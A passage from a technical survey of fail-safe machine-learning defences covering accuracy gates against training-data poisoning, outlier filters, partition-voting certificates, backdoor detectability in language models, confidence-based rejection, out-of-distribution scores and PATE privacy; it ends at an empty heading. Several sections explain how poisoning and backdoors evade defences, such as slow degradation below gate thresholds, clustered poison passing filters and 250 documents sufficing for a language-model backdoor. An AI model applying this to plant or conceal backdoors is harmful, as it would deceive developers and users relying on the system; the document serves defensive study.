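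Few developers can obtain all their data through such channels, so most will have to mix sources that deserve different amounts of trust. Papernot suggests matching the checks to the source. Data from the internet or outside labellers would go through computationally intensive tests for poisoning, while data that a trusted party had collected and labelled could skip them. He suggests treating queries the same way, giving unknown users a robust model that needs more computation and trusted users one that needs less or is more accurate.

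Relaxing checks on trusted sources saves money, but it is hard to reconcile with complete mediation, the principle that everything must be checked, and it gives attackers a reason to target those sources. Koh and colleagues, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), warn that defences built on trusted data are especially vulnerable once an attacker has tampered with that data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to quarantine all external data on isolated systems, even when it comes from reputable suppliers, scan it automatically, and move it to internal systems only after it passes.

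### A gate for each training batch

Scanning looks at the data itself, whereas Papernot's gate for models that keep learning looks at what the data does to the model. Let A(f) be the accuracy of a model f on held-out examples, which the defender trusts and never trains on, and let τ be the largest loss of accuracy the defender will tolerate. A candidate f′, trained on the new batch, replaces the current model f only if

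A(f) − A(f′) ≤ τ

and otherwise the defender discards both the candidate and the batch.

(Papernot speaks of a change in performance, so his version could also stop a suspiciously large gain.)

An accuracy gate limits cumulative damage better when it compares each candidate model with the original model rather than with the one just before it. Suppose the original model has 95% accuracy and the gate tolerates a drop of 0.5 percentage points. If the gate compares each candidate with the previous model, an attacker who controls part of every batch can lower accuracy by exactly 0.5 points each time. Every candidate passes, and after 20 batches accuracy has fallen to 85%. If the gate compares every candidate with the original 95% instead, it rejects anything below 94.5%, so the attacker can lower accuracy by only 0.5 points in total, however many batches the attack lasts.

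However, a fixed reference goes out of date. When the world changes, a candidate that has adapted to the change may do worse on old held-out examples, and the gate will then reject honest batches. The defender therefore has to renew the examples and the reference occasionally, and each renewal lets the attacker cause roughly another 0.5 points of loss. One renewal during the 20 batches would raise the possible loss to about 1 point, still far below 10.

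Chance also limits how small τ can usefully be. For a model with 95% accuracy and 1,000 held-out examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1000) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 points, more than the whole tolerance. With 10,000 examples it is about 0.2 points. Testing both models on the same examples helps, since they will get many of the same ones wrong and much of the noise cancels.

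Because the gate rejects whole batches, an attacker can also stop the model from learning by adding blatantly harmful examples to every batch. The gate then discards the honest examples along with the harmful ones.

The NSA's rule of thumb for telling an attack from ordinary distribution shift is that slow changes in performance are probably natural drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. The rule is reasonable against a hasty attacker, but it gives attackers a reason to go slowly, so a gradual decline should not reassure a defender who uses it.

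A backdoor can pass the held-out accuracy check even if the attacker inserts it all at once, because the held-out examples almost never contain the trigger. Even if a share q of them did, accuracy would fall by at most q. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) observes that training accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because the backdoored model also fits its poisoned training set well.

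Average accuracy hides damage to small groups in the same way. If 50 of 10,000 held-out examples belong to a rare class, a model that gets all 50 wrong loses 0.5 percentage points and still passes. Measuring accuracy for each class would reveal this, but not a trigger that is absent from the held-out set. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that the comparison is invalid if attackers have also poisoned the held-out set.

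### Filtering out individual examples

Judging training data by its effect on the model goes back at least to 2008, when Nelson and colleagues proposed a method for spam filters called reject on negative impact. The defender trains the filter with and without a given email, compares the two versions on a validation set, and drops the email if it makes the filter clearly worse. This works against crude attacks, such as an email stuffed with dictionary words so that the filter learns to treat ordinary language as spam. An email designed to make the filter block one particular future message is much harder to catch, because it barely changes the filter's average performance. The method also needs extra training runs for every email, which is practical for a small spam filter but not for a model trained on billions of documents.

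Outlier removal requires fewer resources. The defender computes the centre of each class and discards the examples furthest from it, assuming that poisoned examples must look unusual to do much damage. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the test error an attacker could cause in a model trained on the filtered data. For a model that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, the bound was 7%. It assumes that the training data resembles the test data, that the filter does not distort the clean data, and that the defender knows the true centres.

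A real defender usually has to estimate the centres from the same data that may contain poison. Suppose 70 honest examples average 0 on some scale, an attacker adds 30 examples at 10, and the filter removes anything more than 8 from the centre. A filter using the true centre would remove the poison, which is 10 away. But the average of all 100 examples is 3, which puts the poison only 7 away, so the filter keeps it. When Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker subvert the filter this way, with 30% of the data poisoned, test error on the digits rose to 40%.

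Koh and colleagues then defeated a wider range of filters. They placed poisoned examples close together, so that each had neighbours and looked normal, and searched only for attacks the filters would let through. With 3% of the data poisoned, the test error of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%. Attacks that ignored the filters mostly failed, so earlier tests had overstated how well the filters worked.

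A clean reference set would protect the centres, but Koh and colleagues point out that trusted data is expensive to collect, and that a defender who had plenty of it could train on it alone.

Even a filter that attackers cannot corrupt needs a well-chosen threshold. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies models that update after every example, with filters set up on clean data. For some target models, a tight enough threshold stops the attacker no matter how many examples they send. With a looser threshold, the attacker can get within a distance ε of the target using a number of examples that grows only as log(1/ε), so each halving of the remaining distance takes about the same number of additional examples.

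Filtering training data is harder for language models. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that filters need extraordinary accuracy because 250 documents can plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker can still get 250 through by planting 250,000. That is a lot of work, but perhaps feasible for someone who can post comments automatically. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of a billion legitimate documents also discards ten million of them.

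### Voting over separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned training data without detecting it, whereas filters try to find it. The method uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of k groups, trains a separate model on each group, and has the k models vote on every input. Because the hash depends only on the example itself, inserting or deleting one example affects only one group, and so at most one vote.

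That is enough for a guarantee. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and n₂ the number for its strongest rival, and let t be 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. No attacker can change the answer by inserting or deleting up to

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. The division by two is there because a vote that switches sides takes one from the winner and gives one to the rival. Suppose 100 models give "cat" 62 votes, "dog" 30 and "bird" 8. Sixteen poisoned examples can at worst produce a tie of 46 to 46, so if "cat" wins ties, the answer is safe against 16. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion plus one insertion, since the altered version may land in a different group.

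*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors. If the margin is large enough on an input that contains a trigger, the answer is the same one that clean training would have given for that input. This helps only if the trigger cannot fool a clean model, because otherwise the attack is evasion and the guarantee preserves the wrong answer.

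Levine and Feizi guaranteed the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. Models can learn digits from a few examples, so a defender can split the data into many groups and still train an accurate model on each to vote on the answer. Photographs are harder to learn, and splitting 50,000 of them into 1,000 groups leaves 50 for each model.

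This trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best achievable defence. The conjecture also implies that more clean data helps a defender who uses voting, because twice the data allows twice as many groups when n is fixed. A single model trained on all the data does not get this benefit against a backdoor.

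The guarantee assumes that one poisoned example can always flip a model's vote, which is usually far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand, then finds the fewest label changes an attacker would need to win the vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and the majority class wins ties. The attacker has to flip four votes, so the standard formula guarantees the result against three changed labels. If each model needs 40 changed labels before it switches, the attacker needs 160, and the guarantee rises to 159.

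On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten groups and using this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, at the median, than 1,000 groups under the standard formula. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that defenders may not need to split the data into so many groups. Their result covers changed labels but not altered images, and the exact calculation is for idealised networks of infinite width, which are mathematically simpler than real ones.

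Other recent work extends voting to new kinds of data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers networks of linked items, where examples are not independent, and separates the data known to be clean from the data that may be poisoned. This suits Papernot's idea of treating sources differently, since only the data that may be poisoned has to be divided. *CARVY-FL* (2026) applies voting to federated learning, in which many clients train a model together without sharing their data. It puts the clients into separate groups, so one malicious client can corrupt only one group's model. The usual defences in federated learning flag unusual updates, so an attacker can evade them by sending updates that look normal.

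Voting also lets the defender refuse to answer when too few models agree. Papernot describes a privacy method called PATE, in which models trained on separate parts of a sensitive dataset vote on labels for a further model. When he and his colleagues released a label only if the vote was nearly unanimous, the labels became more accurate and leaked less about the training data. He notes the resemblance to fail-safe defaults. The same rule would work against poisoning, with the system abstaining whenever ρ is below a required number.

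These defenses are hard to apply to large language models. Training k models, each on 1/k of the data, may take no more compute in total than training one model on all of it, but every answer then requires running k models, and each has learned from much less text. Voting is also simplest when the models choose from a short list of classes, which they don't do when generating prose.

### Whether a poisoned backdoor can stay hidden

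Developers who cannot keep all poisoned data out of training may still try to find the backdoor and block its triggers. Blocking triggers one by one fails if the attacker can always produce new ones, so the defender needs the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. In principle, that rule could work like a digital signature. An attacker with the secret key could make as many valid triggers as they liked, and a defender who had collected thousands of them still could not recognise the next.

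Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot use the labels of poisoned data alone to install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples. Suppose that training on m examples, each labelled as a trigger or not, produces a model that misbehaves on new triggers and on nothing else. That model is a trigger detector learned from m examples, so a defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same training and get an equally good detector.

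Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacked models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on the same amount of data reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Attackers and defenders both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the attacked models had memorised most of their training examples. For three published attacks that hide the trigger in grammar, writing style or word statistics, the defender's accuracy was within about two points of the attacker's.

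The defender needs labelled examples of triggers, though, and there may be none before an attack. Kaneko used an existing search method to try to get them from the model alone, testing it on backdoors that activate only when several phrases appear together. This worked with up to eight phrases, though it took more samples. With ten, most runs failed to recover the rule from 10,000 samples. The theorem is therefore most useful after an incident, or after testers have found a trigger by chance. It concerns recovering the rule and does not guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor.

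Verifying training data also doesn't address attackers who can edit the model directly. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), poisoning changes a model only indirectly and can leave detectable traces in its internal representations, while someone who controls the parameters has finer control. The paper studies backdoors inserted this way that no efficient test can detect, provided a certain computational problem is hard. A company that downloads a finished model therefore cannot count on finding a backdoor by inspection, and needs hashes, signatures and logs for the model as well as the data.

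## Rejecting predictions made with low confidence

A model trained on clean data still makes mistakes, so a fail-safe system has to check predictions as well as training data. The check that needs the least extra computation uses the highest of the softmax probabilities the classifier already produces. If that probability is below a threshold, the system gives no answer. Designers have to choose the threshold, and they need some reason to think the probability reflects how likely the prediction is to be correct.

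### Chow's rule

The right cut-off depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with a refusal. C. K. Chow studied rejection in character recognition in 1957. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) credits Chow with working out, in a 1970 paper, the best policy when both harms are known.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs d and a right answer costs nothing. Let p(j | x) be the true probability that class j is correct for input x. A system that answers j is wrong with probability 1 − p(j | x), which is also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable class, at an expected cost of 1 − maxⱼ p(j | x). Rejecting costs d whatever the input, so the system should answer only if

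maxⱼ p(j | x) ≥ 1 − d

With d = 0.1, a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal a penalty of 0.1, so the system answers only when the top class has a probability of at least 0.9. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 inputs have a top probability of 0.98 and the other 200 have one of 0.7. Answering them all gives an expected total penalty of 800 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.3 = 76. Rejecting the 200 doubtful inputs lowers it to 16 + 200 × 0.1 = 36. The rule never rejects anything once d reaches 1 − 1/K, because the top of K classes always has a probability of at least 1/K. With three classes, that threshold is two thirds.

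The derivation uses true probabilities, but a softmax output is only an estimate of them. The insurer's model in Papernot's example assigned 93.6% to "low risk" for the nearsighted patient, so the system would answer under this rule. The rule also treats every mistake as equally bad, although an insurer presumably loses more by pricing a cancer patient as healthy than by pricing a healthy patient as having cancer.

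### Trading coverage for accuracy

Often nobody can quantify how much harm a refusal does. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that disengages and hands the car back to the driver. The paper's method lets the user choose an acceptable error rate instead of having to quantify that harm.

Their selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The classifier f predicts a class, and the selection function g(x) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it rejects. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Coverage φ, the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk R, the error rate among those answers, are

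φ = E[ g(x) ]

R = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) g(x) ] / φ

A system that answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 16 of those 800 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2%.

The selection function compares a confidence score with a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv mainly use the maximum softmax probability. This score has to rank the inputs the classifier gets right above those it gets wrong, but it doesn't have to be an accurate probability. They also tried a score that takes more computation, which repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the output varies. It did about as well as the softmax score on small photographs but worse on ImageNet, a large and varied image collection. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, its error rate was over 20%, compared with 10% for the softmax score.

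Plotting selective risk at every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but not always. According to Doku, accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if, for any two confidence levels a < b, the predictions with confidence between a and b are on average no more accurate than those at b or above. Raising the threshold from a to b removes the lower group, which lowers accuracy if that group was more accurate. An attacker who can make the model give wrong answers with very high confidence creates this situation on purpose, since a stricter threshold then discards legitimate inputs and keeps the attacks.

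### Setting the threshold on held-out data

To choose a threshold, Geifman and El-Yaniv set aside m labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on and sort them by confidence. Suppose that n of them pass a candidate threshold and the classifier gets k of those wrong. The observed error rate k/n may be low by luck, so they compute an upper bound b on the true rate by solving

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′

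The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate were b. If the true rate were above b, the probability of so few errors would be less than δ′. If b is below the target, the search tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. It halves the remaining range each time, so it takes about log₂ m steps. The bound could fail by chance at any step, so δ′ is the permitted probability of failure, δ, divided by the number of steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selective risk on new examples from the same distribution is then no higher than the computed bound.

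The procedure needs a fair amount of data. With 5,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.001, the search takes 13 steps. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the examples it answers, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ′, and certifying a 1% error rate still needs about 940 answered examples.

With these settings, Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a CIFAR-10 network that got about 6.5% of images wrong when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1%, the selective version answered 78.6% of test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On harder tasks, the networks answered a smaller share of images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the share was only 21% with a 2% target. On ImageNet, also with a 2% target, their better network answered 59% of images when any of its top five guesses could count as right, and 26% when only the first guess counted.

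Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, examined what happens when labelled examples are scarce. He fixed 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size in advance and required all their bounds to hold at once with 95% probability. With 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images and a 5% target error rate, the best rule used entropy, a measure of how widely the softmax spreads its probability. It answered 84.8% of test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The error rate was well below the target because the bound has to allow for an unlucky sample, which makes the system reject some images it could have answered.

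With only 250 held-out images, a threshold can be certified as meeting the 5% target only if it accepts at least 171 of them and the classifier gets every one right. Any mistakes raise that minimum. Some thresholds on the softmax scores met this requirement, but none did on a score based on distance from typical training examples. When no threshold qualifies, Gogulapati's procedure rejects every input, which applies the fail-safe default to the choice of threshold too.

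### The gap to a perfect ranking

A confidence score can only choose which answers to withhold, so even a perfect one has limits. Suppose a classifier is right on a share a of all inputs. The best accuracy that any ranking can reach at coverage c is

min(1, a/c)

If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly (a = 0.90), a perfect confidence ranking puts those 900 first, so the system can answer up to 90% of inputs without a mistake. At a coverage of c = 0.95, it must answer 950 inputs, 50 of them wrongly, so its accuracy is 900/950, or 94.7%. With a perfect ranking, Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network could have answered about 93.5% of images without errors. It actually answered 78.6%, with an error rate just under 1%.

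Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall at each coverage level the selective-classification gap, Δ(c), and bound it by a sum of five parts:

Δ(c) ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc

| Part | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes noise (ε_Bayes) | Some inputs do not settle their own label, so even the best possible classifier errs on them | Cleaner labels, where the labelling is at fault |
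| Approximation error (ε_approx) | The model is too simple to match the best possible classifier | A larger or pretrained model |
| Ranking error (ε_rank) | The score places some likely mistakes above likely right answers | A score that orders the inputs differently |
| Statistical noise (ε_stat) | The evaluation uses a finite sample | More held-out examples |
| Optimisation error and shift (ε_misc) | Training stops short of the best fit, or the inputs change | Better training, and detecting or adapting to the shift |

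Let η(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer on x is right. The ranking error is the average of η over the share c of inputs where η is highest, minus its average over the inputs the system accepts. It is zero when the score selects the inputs with the highest η.

A measured gap can't be divided cleanly among the five parts because they overlap. A stronger model, for instance, usually ranks its answers better too. But the experiments show that each part matters. When a 4-billion-parameter language model answered multiple-choice questions, the gap averaged over all coverage levels was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

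Many engineers try to improve confidence scores by calibrating them, so that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number T before the softmax. A T above 1 makes an overconfident model less confident. But if calibration lowers every input's confidence without changing the order, rejecting the least confident 20% of inputs removes the same inputs as before and leaves the same mistakes.

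Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one input has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the first has the higher confidence, 0.576 to 0.512. At T = 3 the second does, 0.428 to 0.411. The higher temperature gives more weight to both of the first input's lower-scoring classes, while the second input already had a second class scoring almost as high as the first.

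They argue that such swaps are rare because the order of two inputs changes only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak because two inputs that have swapped, like these two, stay swapped as T rises further. Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks of different sizes and left the gap almost unchanged.

Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Networks trained from different starting points tend to disagree on hard inputs, so the average contains information that no single softmax has. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a method that needs less computation because it compares versions of one model saved during training.

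Engineers can check whether the ranking can be improved by training a small second network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If the second network predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, there is room for improvement. Rabanser and Papernot found almost none on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, they found plenty for the plain softmax, with or without temperature scaling, but little for the group of five networks. On a dataset of 196 car models, only the group had little room for improvement.

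### Why the guarantee fails under distribution shift

Training fits the softmax probabilities to one distribution, and the held-out examples used to set the rejection threshold come from that same distribution. If new inputs come from a different distribution, the probabilities may no longer rank right answers above wrong ones, and the error rate measured on the held-out examples no longer bounds the error rate on the new inputs.

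Suppose a system answers 80% of familiar inputs with a certified error rate of 1%. Then a tenth of its inputs start to come from classes absent from its training data, and half of those pass the threshold. Half is not a pessimistic guess, since the WiFi gesture network assigned high confidence to roughly half or more of its unknown gestures. Of 1,000 inputs, the system answers 720 familiar ones with about 7 errors and 50 unfamiliar ones with 50 errors. The selective risk is now 57/770, or 7.4%, more than seven times the certified rate. Coverage has only fallen from 80% to 77%, so an operator who watches the rejection rate might not notice the problem.

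Rabanser and Papernot measured how shift affects the gap between accuracy and the perfect-ordering bound. They first trained a classifier on a toy problem, separating two interlocking crescents of points, and found that shearing, rotating or moving the test points widened the gap. They then applied 15 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images, including blur, fog and heavy compression, and the gap grew as the damage got more severe. The same problem appeared without artificial damage on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. Both sets of images show the same kind of tissue and the same two classes, but refusing the least confident predictions no longer left mostly easy ones.

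Changes over time can leave confidence unrelated to accuracy. Doku tested film recommendations with a confidence score based on how many ratings the system already had. The score worked when the main problem was a lack of data, as with new users. When Doku trained on older ratings and tested on newer ones, raising the threshold lowered accuracy as often as rejecting inputs at random did. A long rating history is a poor guide to what someone likes after their tastes have changed. Scores that used recent activity or disagreement between models did better but did not fully fix the problem.

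Guarantees for numerical predictions fail in a similar way. Conformal prediction, for example, uses errors on held-out data to set the width of an interval that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested twelve methods, some of them conformal, on seven engineering datasets with a target probability of 95%. On familiar data, the conformal intervals contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Eleven of the twelve methods still always gave an interval under conditions outside the training data, such as concrete older than any specimen the model had seen, but their intervals contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average, depending on the method.

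The twelfth method could reject inputs because it compared them with the old ones and gave no finite interval when it had too little relevant data. It rejected 85% of the shifted inputs on average. The reliability of its remaining answers was mostly close to the target, although on the concrete data only 67% of its few finite intervals contained the true value. Tuning the methods on familiar data did not help under the severe shift, because gains on familiar data predicted almost nothing about gains on unfamiliar data.

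Guarantees that hold for arbitrary test inputs need a different method, one that uses the test inputs themselves.

### High confidence far from all training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of ReLU networks, a very common kind, eventually rises as inputs become stranger.

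A ReLU network consists of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx moves steadily outward and, because the regions are convex and finite in number, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class k is

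fₖ(αx) = α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed for that region. The differences between scores then grow in proportion to α, and the softmax probability of the leading class approaches 1. If the leader of two classes gains 2 points for every unit of α, and the constants are equal, its confidence is 88% at α = 1, 98% at α = 2 and 99.995% at α = 5. The proof only requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which hardly ever happens in a trained network.

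No confidence threshold below 1 can reject all such inputs. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the scores by T only means α must be larger. Anyone who can submit arbitrarily large inputs can therefore make a real ReLU network's confidence exceed the threshold.

The theorem assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. It may matter more for models that take numbers typed into a form, where a misplaced decimal point can put an input far outside the training data.

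Image networks are still overconfident in practice. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles. Its mean confidence was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. When the researchers searched for small changes to each noise image that raised the network's confidence, mean confidence rose to 1.000 and the threshold accepted every altered image.

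They reduced this problem by adding noise images to the training data. At each training step, the method searches near a noise image for the point where the network is most confident and trains the network to assign equal probability to every class there. Confidence on the deliberately chosen noise fell from 1.000 to 0.112, and the share of house numbers that passed fell from 78% to 12%, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The training made almost no difference to CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data, and about 71% still passed. The theorem still holds for the retrained network, but typical noise had to be scaled by a factor of about 45, up from about 8, to reach 99.9% confidence.

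Hein and colleagues proved that another type of network does assign low confidence to inputs far from the training data. It computes its scores from how close an input is to the training examples, so all the scores shrink towards zero as the input moves away, and the softmax then gives every class about the same probability.

### Withholding labels to protect privacy

A system can also refuse to answer because the answer would reveal too much. PATE, the voting method that Papernot compares with fail-safe defaults, originally could not do this. Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) assessed it against Saltzer and Schroeder's principles in *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*. They found fail-safe defaults "difficult to apply", because the method gave everyone the same access under all circumstances. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) added a way to refuse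 in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*.

In PATE, voting models called "teachers" label public data for a "student" model, the only model the developers release. As in partition voting, each record can influence only one vote. If 240 of 250 teachers agree, changing one vote can't change the label, so the label reveals almost nothing about any single record. If they split 125 to 125, one record could decide the label.

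Let nⱼ be the number of votes for class j. To check for agreement, the system adds random noise to the largest count and tests whether the result reaches a threshold T:

maxⱼ nⱼ + N(0, σ₁²) ≥ T

If it does, the system adds fresh, usually much smaller, noise N(0, σ₂²) to each count and releases the class with the highest total. Otherwise it releases no label, and the student skips that example. The check needs noise because disagreement among the teachers itself reveals information about their data.

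For two classes, the bound on the chance that noise changes the winner is ½ erfc((n₁ − n₂)/2σ₂), where erfc is a standard function that falls very quickly as its argument grows. With 250 teachers and σ₂ = 40, this is about 1 in 10,000 for a vote of 230 to 20 and about 36% for a vote of 135 to 115. Releasing the label from a close vote therefore loses more privacy, and that label is also more likely to be wrong, so withholding it helps both privacy and accuracy.

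The table compares students trained with the original method to those trained with the consensus threshold. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The privacy guarantees also allow a probability δ of failure, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸ depending on the dataset.

| Dataset | Original PATE | With consensus threshold | Accuracy without privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.1% at ε = 8.03 | 98.5% at ε = 1.97 | 99.2% |
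| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.7% at ε = 8.19 | 91.6% at ε = 4.96 | 92.8% |
| Adult (census records) | 83.0% at ε = 2.66 | 83.7% at ε = 1.90 | 85.0% |
| Glyph (150 printed symbols) | 72.4% at ε = 4.3 | 75.5% at ε = 2.03 | 82.2% |

Accuracy and privacy improved on all four datasets. For Glyph, the paper elsewhere gives 73.5% at ε = 1.02, which is also better than the original result. Refusing requests accounts for only part of the gain. Papernot and colleagues also switched from Laplace to Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often and so changes the winner less often. On Glyph, the system refused only about 1,300 of 12,000 requests.

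A stricter threshold gives more protection but loses more useful labels. When Papernot and colleagues set T equal to the total number of teachers, 5,000, the system stopped answering requests with poor agreement. It also refused many requests on which nearly all the teachers agreed, although answering them would have used almost none of the privacy budget. The consensus check itself uses some of the budget on every request, including those the system refuses. In a later version, which also skipped labels the student could already predict, the checks used between a third and a half of the budget.

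The method's privacy guarantee does not fail safely. Abadi and colleagues point out that a guarantee of this type may fail with probability δ, and that such a failure compromises privacy rather than accuracy. The consensus threshold makes the system refuse when the teachers disagree, but it does not remove δ.

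## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

A model can be highly confident about an input even when the training data is not relevant to it. Low confidence is also hard to interpret. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) explain in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* that a model may give two labels equal probability either because the input is ambiguous or because it resembles nothing in the training data.

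Papernot suggests estimating how much support a prediction has in the training data, which would give a fail-safe system a better basis for deciding whether to answer. Developers can also use the estimate to choose which new examples to label first.

Detecting inputs that lie far from the training data is known as OOD detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, notes that earlier work had never formally defined "out-of-distribution". It calls a distribution OOD if, for any share δ below 1, some region contains more than δ of that distribution's probability and essentially none of the training distribution's. For example, photographs of cars are OOD for an animal classifier. This definition applies to whole distributions, but a detector has to judge one input at a time. It computes a score, defined here so that higher means more familiar, and rejects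 the input if the score is below a threshold.

### Scores from a trained classifier

The energy score needs only the raw class scores oⱼ that the classifier computes before the softmax. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

and use −E(x) as the familiarity score. In the insurance example, the raw scores 1, 0 and 4 give −E = 4.07. Subtracting ten from each leaves the softmax percentages unchanged but lowers −E to −5.93. The energy score therefore distinguishes a patient who fits "low risk" well from one who merely fits it least badly, provided that the poor fit shows up as low raw scores.

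The logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy E(x) plus the largest raw score. Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high top score, so the two terms partly cancel. Liu and colleagues give the example of a network trained on CIFAR-10 that assigned confidence 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to a house number, while −E was 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second. With thresholds that let 95% of CIFAR-10 images through, softmax confidence accepted 51% of OOD images on average over six datasets, and energy accepted 33%. Further training to give unrelated web images a high energy cut the 33% to 3.3%.

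Ordinary training does not guarantee that unfamiliar inputs have high energy. It raises the correct class's score on training examples, but adding the same number to all of an input's scores changes its energy without changing the loss. Energy also has a problem similar to the one Hein and colleagues proved for confidence. If a ReLU network's highest raw score keeps growing as an input moves outward, −E grows too, and the detector rates the input as increasingly familiar.

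Other scores measure distance directly. They use the network's features z(x), the list of numbers it computes just before the raw scores. For the Mahalanobis distance, the defender calculates the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features usually vary around those averages. The score is

s(x) = −min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the normal spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A deviation of 5 units from the class average adds 0.25 to the squared distance along the first feature and 25 along the second. Mahalanobis++, a 2025 refinement, first scales every feature vector to the same length.

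This method treats each class as a single cloud of points. If a class of cars forms two clusters, one of front views and one of side views, its average may fall in the empty space between them, and an OOD input there would look perfectly central. A nearest-neighbour score avoids the problem by using the distance to the k-th closest training example:

s(x) = −‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

The defender then has to store the features of the training set and search them for every query. Storing them conflicts with another security principle, least privilege, under which Papernot imagines a system losing access to its training data once training ends.

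### Likelihood under a generative model

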